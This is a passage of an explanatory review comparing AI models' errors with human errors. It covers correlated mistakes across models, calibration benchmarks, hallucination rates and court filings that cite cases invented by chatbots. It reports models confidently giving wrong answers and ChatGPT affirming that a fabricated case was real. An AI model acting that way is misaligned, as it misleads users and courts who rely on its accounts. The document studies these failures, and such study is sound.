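Models can also match people's accuracy for different reasons. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked six models and 160 people to form the plurals of invented words. In English, for example, the plural of "sottle" should be "sottles". The models were about as accurate as people, so they had learned more than a list of plurals.

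The models were more accurate in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek. Pantelidou and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends more on how many people speak a language, and therefore how much text there is to learn from, than on how complex its grammar is. This conclusion rests on very few languages. Both explanations predict that models will do best in English and second best in Spanish, and they differ only on whether Greek or Catalan will be harder. Some of the models were also old, including GPT-3.5 and the even older BERT.

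### Errors in recognising images

Geirhos and colleagues applied their measure of error consistency to people and image classifiers in 2020. The classifiers got many of the same pictures wrong, but their error consistency with people was little above chance. LeGris and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern with ARC puzzles, where the models agreed with one another more than with people. The 2020 classifiers could only label pictures, so we can't assume that current vision-language models would give the same result.

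Current models can describe a whole scene, so their errors take more varied forms. If a description omits an umbrella in someone's hand, the model may not have detected it, may have mistaken it for something else, or may have recognised it and left it out. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) distinguishes these cases with further questions. The researchers first ask the model whether there is an object near some landmark in the picture, then ask it to name the object. If it answers correctly, they count the omission as an error in understanding the scene.

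This distinction is useful when comparing models with people, because people leave out most of what they see when they describe a picture. Someone who doesn't mention an umbrella has usually judged it unimportant. Without the further questions, a researcher could mistake a difference in what people and models mention for a difference in what they can detect.

### Mistakes that different models share

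Models often give the same wrong answer as one another, even when different companies made them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used two public collections of test results to examine how often pairs of models agree when both are wrong. Two Meta models agreed on 97% of such questions, which is unsurprising because one is based on the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and they have no publicly stated relationship.

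Agreement was greater among models that shared characteristics such as their developer, and among more accurate models. One possible reason for the second result is that accurate models get the ordinary questions right. The questions they still get wrong may be misleading ones, where one wrong option is especially attractive, or ones with a mistake in the answer key. Accurate models would then agree with one another even if they worked differently.

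The way researchers count shared errors affects the result. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 of 100 questions, and both are wrong on 8 of these, with the same wrong answer on 6. They agree on 75% of the questions that both fail. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides instead by all the questions that at least one model fails:

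shared failure = (both wrong with the same answer) / (at least one wrong)

At least one model is wrong on 20 + 20 − 8 = 32 questions, so the result is 6/32, or 19%. This measure depends on both which questions the models get wrong and which wrong answers they give, while the other depends only on the wrong answers they give. The researchers also estimate how much agreement to expect, based on how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question. Without this comparison, one attractive wrong option could make any two models look related.

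Asking several models helps less when they make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right on 99.6%.

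For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* infers from this that the models collectively know the answers. That goes too far, because some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. When 15 models choose among a few options, at least one will often be right by chance.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) provides weaker evidence of the same effect. It compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, and reports that all four were wrong on six of them and often chose the same wrong option. The sample is too small to settle how much of this was coincidence. The paper's possible explanations include similar training texts, shared misconceptions and flawed questions.

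Several models that agree are therefore more like people who have all read the same newspaper than like independent witnesses. Agreement among people is also unreliable when a question misleads most of them. A vote among Studdiford and Lupyan's participants would have produced a nearly unanimous wrong answer about the stew.

### Which models the comparisons cover

The table sorts the main findings by rate, location and form. It includes only studies that compared models with people, except for McCoy and colleagues' work on probability.

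| Study | Models | Rate of errors | Location of errors | Form of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGris and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B | Lower than people's in two configurations, higher in two | Mostly different from people's | Hard to tell from people's in the two better configurations |
| Studdiford and Lupyan | 46 models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 | Lower than people's in the best models | Similar to people's, but less so in the best models | Only one wrong answer was possible |
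| Chen and colleagues | A range of language models | Higher than people's | Includes recognising shapes, which people find easy | Not compared here |
| Pantelidou and colleagues | Six models, including GPT-4 and Grok 3 | Close to people's | More in Catalan and Greek | Not compared here |
| McCoy and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and later o1-preview | No human comparison | More on improbable answers and rare tasks | Sometimes fluent but unrelated sentences |

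None of these models is among the best available. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B are fairly small open models, and LeGris and colleagues note that the most capable models now score close to perfectly on the ARC puzzles they used. GPT-5.2 is well behind the newest models, and GPT-4 and o1-preview are two or more years old. The figures from *Embers of Autoregression* in particular describe how language models used to fail, and o1-preview had already overcome part of the problem.

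Repeating the comparison with the best models would be hard because they would make too few errors on the same puzzles. Researchers would need harder puzzles, on which people would also make more errors. LeGris and colleagues' results suggest that the best models' remaining errors might look fairly human, because the more accurate configurations chose the wrong feature more often and made fewer errors that fitted no category. But that trend comes from only two models, one of them at three settings.

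## Where errors fall in everyday use, and whether models signal them

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that human mistakes cluster at the edges of what a person knows and often come with admissions of ignorance. Someone who hasn't learned calculus, for example, will usually get several calculus questions wrong, and if asked about one of them, she may well say that she doesn't know. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' mistakes are instead scattered across subjects, so that a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to say that cabbages eat goats, and that models state their mistakes as confidently as truths.

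Schneier and Sanders give examples rather than measurements, and they also list similarities. For instance, both people and models may change their answers when someone rewords a question. Researchers can separately test their three claims about how models differ from people: models' errors don't cluster by topic or difficulty, models are no less confident when they are wrong, and they rarely say "I don't know".

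### Whether errors cluster

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4. The tasks included sums, anagrams and questions about nearby cities. People estimated how often the average person would fail each kind of task, and the models failed more often on the tasks that people expected to be hard.

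But the models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy on the easiest tasks, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones. A user who had seen a model add 50-digit numbers might reasonably have trusted it with 3913 + 92, but it could still get that wrong.

Newer models make far fewer errors on easy questions. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 mathematics questions from Korea's college entrance exam, along with the error rates of hundreds of thousands of students. With extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% right and GPT-5.1 got 93.2%. When Park and colleagues plotted leading models' error rates against those of students, the fitted line started below zero and rose with difficulty. These models' few errors therefore tended to fall on questions that many students also got wrong.

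The match is loose, however, as the students' error rate explained only 18% of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy with extended reasoning. Extended reasoning also introduced some mistakes on easier questions. GPT-OSS-120B failed four of the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of students got wrong, though it had usually solved those four without extended reasoning.

Errors also cluster in other subjects. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 problems about finding the best explanation for something, and reports that human accuracy was 84.6% on problems that at least three quarters of the models solved, but 48.7% on those that at least three quarters failed. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that the models were almost perfect overall and that their errors were concentrated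 in probability calculations with Bayes' rule and knowledge that is still changing, both of which a doctor would probably find difficult too.

Word puzzles fit this pattern less well. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words such as "data", "toon" and "papa", which over 80% of people found in a puzzle but models missed over 92% of the time. All three words repeat a letter, so the failures may have a pattern of their own, but three words are too few to establish one. Models can also solve puzzles that people miss. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of 200 Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong.

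Errors are therefore not spread evenly, contrary to Schneier and Sanders, but users may still be unable to predict them. Errors can cluster on problems that are hard for models but not for people. On ARC puzzles, models' failures resembled other models' failures more than they resembled people's. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that as a model gets better at reasoning, how hard people find a problem becomes a worse guide to whether the model will fail on it.

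Models can also fail a question they usually answer correctly. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how many easy questions models get right every time they are asked. The best model scored 92.4%. Repetition makes this standard much stricter, since a model that answers a question correctly 99.9% of the time has only a 90% chance of doing so a hundred times in a row. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model gets 7.6% of easy questions wrong.

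### Predicting one answer from another

People usually judge someone's ability from a few examples. If a colleague can solve problems in economics, we assume she can also do the arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) tested how well such inferences work for language models. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these predictions across 79 kinds of task.

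For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it could answer the other. When their estimate did change, they could be badly misled. For example, participants became more confident that a model could do a short calculation after seeing it solve an economics problem, but Llama-2-70B solved the economics problem and got the calculation wrong. Llama-2-70B also worked out where Claire was playing after several footballers had swapped positions, but failed on an almost identical question about Alice.

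A more capable model can therefore make more errors in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the weaker model is limited will give it only arithmetic, and all its answers will be right. If the same user concludes that the stronger model can do any mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

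Vafa and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. They trained a small network to predict people's estimates, then scored eight models by how well those predictions would guide a user in deciding when to rely on them. GPT-4 had the best score when the user relied on a model whenever its estimated chance of being right was above 50%. It had the worst score when mistakes were so serious that the user required 99%, but the eight scores at that threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so the reversal is slight. The models are from 2023 or earlier, and users may since have learned not to judge a model as they would a colleague.

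### Confidence when the answer is wrong

Even if a user can't predict which questions a model will get wrong, the model's stated confidence might reveal it. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The Brier score measures how close their confidence comes to the results:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

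| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Brier score | Errors among the 20 least confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every question | 80 of 100 | 0.16 | About 4, if chosen at random |
| B | 95% on 80 questions, 20% on the other 20 | 76 of 80, and 4 of 20 | 0.07 | 16 |
| C | 99% on every question | 80 of 100 | 0.20 | About 4, if chosen at random |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's confidence helps a reader find the mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this second property metacognitive sensitivity, and reports that it varies between models, tasks and subjects. Schneier and Sanders claim that models are equally confident when right and wrong, which describes A and C.

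*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested which pattern real models follow by giving 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asking for a probability with each answer. A volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and one minute for each. The last column of the table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

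| Answerer | Accuracy | Brier score | Average calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 8.6 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 34.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 resembled B. It was right more often when it stated higher confidence, and on average it was slightly underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came closer to Schneier and Sanders' description, since its stated confidence had little relation to whether it was right. Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 that someone would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

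Some questions were about facts the models could not have known, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. On these questions, the better models generally put their chance of being right at about 25%, which is what random guessing among four options would give. They were right more often than that, possibly because some options were more plausible than others. So these models could recognise that they were guessing, at least when the researchers asked them for a probability.

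One volunteer cannot represent people in general, who are often overconfident themselves. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes a larger comparison, in which people answered 66% of the questions correctly. When they said they were 100% sure, they were about as overconfident as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. But they called nearly 35% of their answers a coin toss, and overall they were much less overconfident than models of similar accuracy. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), however, cites research in which people's and models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well.

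*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) notes that people tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. The confidence of the three models tested, which included GPT-4o, varied less with difficulty. Telling a model to answer as an expert or a layman changed its confidence but not its accuracy, so the change in confidence was misleading.

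### Readiness to say "I don't know"

Most users don't ask for probabilities, so it also matters whether a model declines to answer questions it can't answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues found that declining became rarer between the earliest models and GPT-4, as wrong answers replaced evasive or irrelevant ones. The models also didn't decline much more often on harder questions.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions. Models gain a point for a right answer, lose one for a wrong answer and get nothing for declining to answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Overall scores run from −100 to 100. In November 2025 the best score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 43, according to *All evaluations* by Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test.

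Much of this improvement could come from knowing more facts, rather than from declining more often. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + declined answers)

According to Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*, GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, a record in spring 2026, but had a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so GPT-5.5 must have answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and declined only 6%. Claude Opus 4.7's hallucination rate was 36%. The more recent Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% right. Its index, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 43, so it must have answered about 24% wrongly and declined about 9%, for a hallucination rate of roughly 73%. It was the most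 accurate model on the list, but when it didn't have the right answer, it still usually gave a wrong one.

Other models decline much more readily. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports a rate of 22% for Grok 4.20, a record low in March 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a much lower figure for an unreleased Google model on an updated version of the test. If the rate is defined the same way, that model got fewer than 3% of the questions wrong, since it got at least 45% right. A low rate isn't impressive in itself. The lowest in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined nearly every question it didn't get right.

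Some language models do decline to answer when they don't know something. Developers can influence how readily a model declines, and scoring rules that reward guessing may make it less likely to. The model also needs some internal signal that it may be wrong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a measure of GPT-4o's internal confidence closely tracked its error rate. The measure also predicted when the model would decline to answer, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of other predictors, such as the question's difficulty.

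### Invented citations in court

Tests with known answers may not represent the mistakes that people encounter at work. Some of the best-documented of these mistakes appear in court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. The judge described the legal analysis in one of the invented decisions as gibberish, so a careful reader could have noticed the problem.

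Voss reports that a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases with citations invented by AI by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, the court ordered attorneys to pay more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

We can't calculate an error rate from this count because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI. The increase could come from wider use or closer scrutiny, even if the models improved. Lawyers also cited cases wrongly long before chatbots existed, and a fair comparison would need filings on similar matters by lawyers who worked without AI, which the count doesn't include.

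The count also includes only errors that somebody noticed. An opposing lawyer can discover that a case doesn't exist by searching for it, but she has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument. Suppose filings contain 100 invented cases and 100 misdescribed ones, and readers notice 90 of the invented cases and 10 of the misdescribed ones. Invented cases would then make up 90% of the known errors but only half of all errors.

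Tests in which researchers check every claim suggest that this bias matters. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a set of 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions. On the research questions, web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's rate of invented or wrong references, the easiest mistake to notice, from 38.6% to 7%. But the rate at which sources failed to support its claims was still 29.5%, down from 83.9% without search.

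### Program code and catalogues of errors

Programming errors are often easy to notice, since a program that calls a nonexistent function usually stops with an error message when it reaches that line. In other cases the code runs but does the wrong thing. Chacón Sartori (2025) argues in *Architectures of Error* that human and machine errors in code have different causes even when they look alike. People introduce security flaws because they are tired, don't know about a threat, underestimate a risk or have a deadline, and occasionally they do it on purpose. Models introduce them by reproducing insecure patterns from their training data, or because those data contained no examples of a new kind of attack.

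He illustrates the difficulty with a program that shares tasks among several workers running at the same time. A model can easily write the standard commands that prevent two workers from changing the same data at once. It may still fail to ensure that a task which could not be assigned returns to the queue without the program immediately retrying the same failed combination. A reviewer who recognises the standard commands might assume that the rest of the code is sound too.

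This is a philosophical argument supported by examples, and models and programmers differ less than it suggests. Models learned the insecure patterns from code that people wrote, and programmers also copy code they don't fully understand. Chacón Sartori holds that a model cannot recognise its own failures without a criterion that people supply. But programmers also rely on tests and colleagues to find their mistakes, and models that run their code can correct at least some of theirs.

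Whether a language model struggles with the same code as people depends on the model. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested both on programs deliberately made hard to read. Across tasks, the accuracy of small models trained to reason correlated with people's accuracy at 0.30 to 0.47, while the correlation was close to zero for models trained mainly on code or on following instructions. A general difference between human and machine architecture doesn't explain why these two kinds of language model differ.

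*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sampled about 7,000 wrong answers that 83 models gave on 35 datasets. A language model identified the first major mistake in each answer and sorted the mistakes into 17 categories. Faulty logical reasoning was the most common, followed by leaving out something the task required. Factual errors, which receive far more attention, ranked eleventh.

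That ranking depends on the choice of datasets, which included many reasoning and programming tasks, and on how a model sorted the errors. The catalogue contains no human answers, so it can't show that any category is typical of machines; students, for example, also often answer only half of a question.

### What a reviewer can still rely on

People who check other people's work often rely on mistakes appearing in clusters, looking odd, or coming where the writer expressed doubt. An editor who finds three wrong dates in a chapter will check the remaining dates, and one who finds none in the first ten pages may check the rest less carefully. If a junior colleague marks a passage "I think this is right, but please check", the editor knows to check that passage.

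Current models still make enough of their errors on harder material that it deserves closer checking. But a model that gets a hard question right can still get an easy one wrong, so easy answers need checking too. Hesitation is a useful sign of error in some models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, though a reviewer may have to ask how sure the model is. In others, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it is almost useless. Before relying on a model's confidence, a reviewer should therefore test the model on questions she can already answer.

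Oddness is probably the least reliable of these signs. Anyone would notice if a model claimed that cabbages eat goats, but an omission leaves nothing odd on the page. An inaccurate description of a court case can read as well as an accurate one, and so can a confident report on an X-ray the model never received. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check models' answers, the participants often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as hard. They did better on easy sums and many anagrams, where anyone can check the answer directly.

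Fluency can make errors harder to notice. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people rate chatbots' answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the raters relied more on how well an answer was written and structured, and accepted wrong answers that were well formed. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so they can't separate the effects of difficulty, fatigue and the forms.

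Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in different words. This can expose errors that vary between attempts, but not a misconception that the model repeats every time. Asking a second model can also fail to expose an error. In the medical genetics study, models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions.

Spot checks also often miss errors that are few and scattered. Suppose a filing cites 50 cases and misdescribes two of them. A reviewer who checks ten of the cases at random will miss both errors 64% of the time. To be sure of finding both, she would have to read all 50 decisions and compare each with the filing's description of it.
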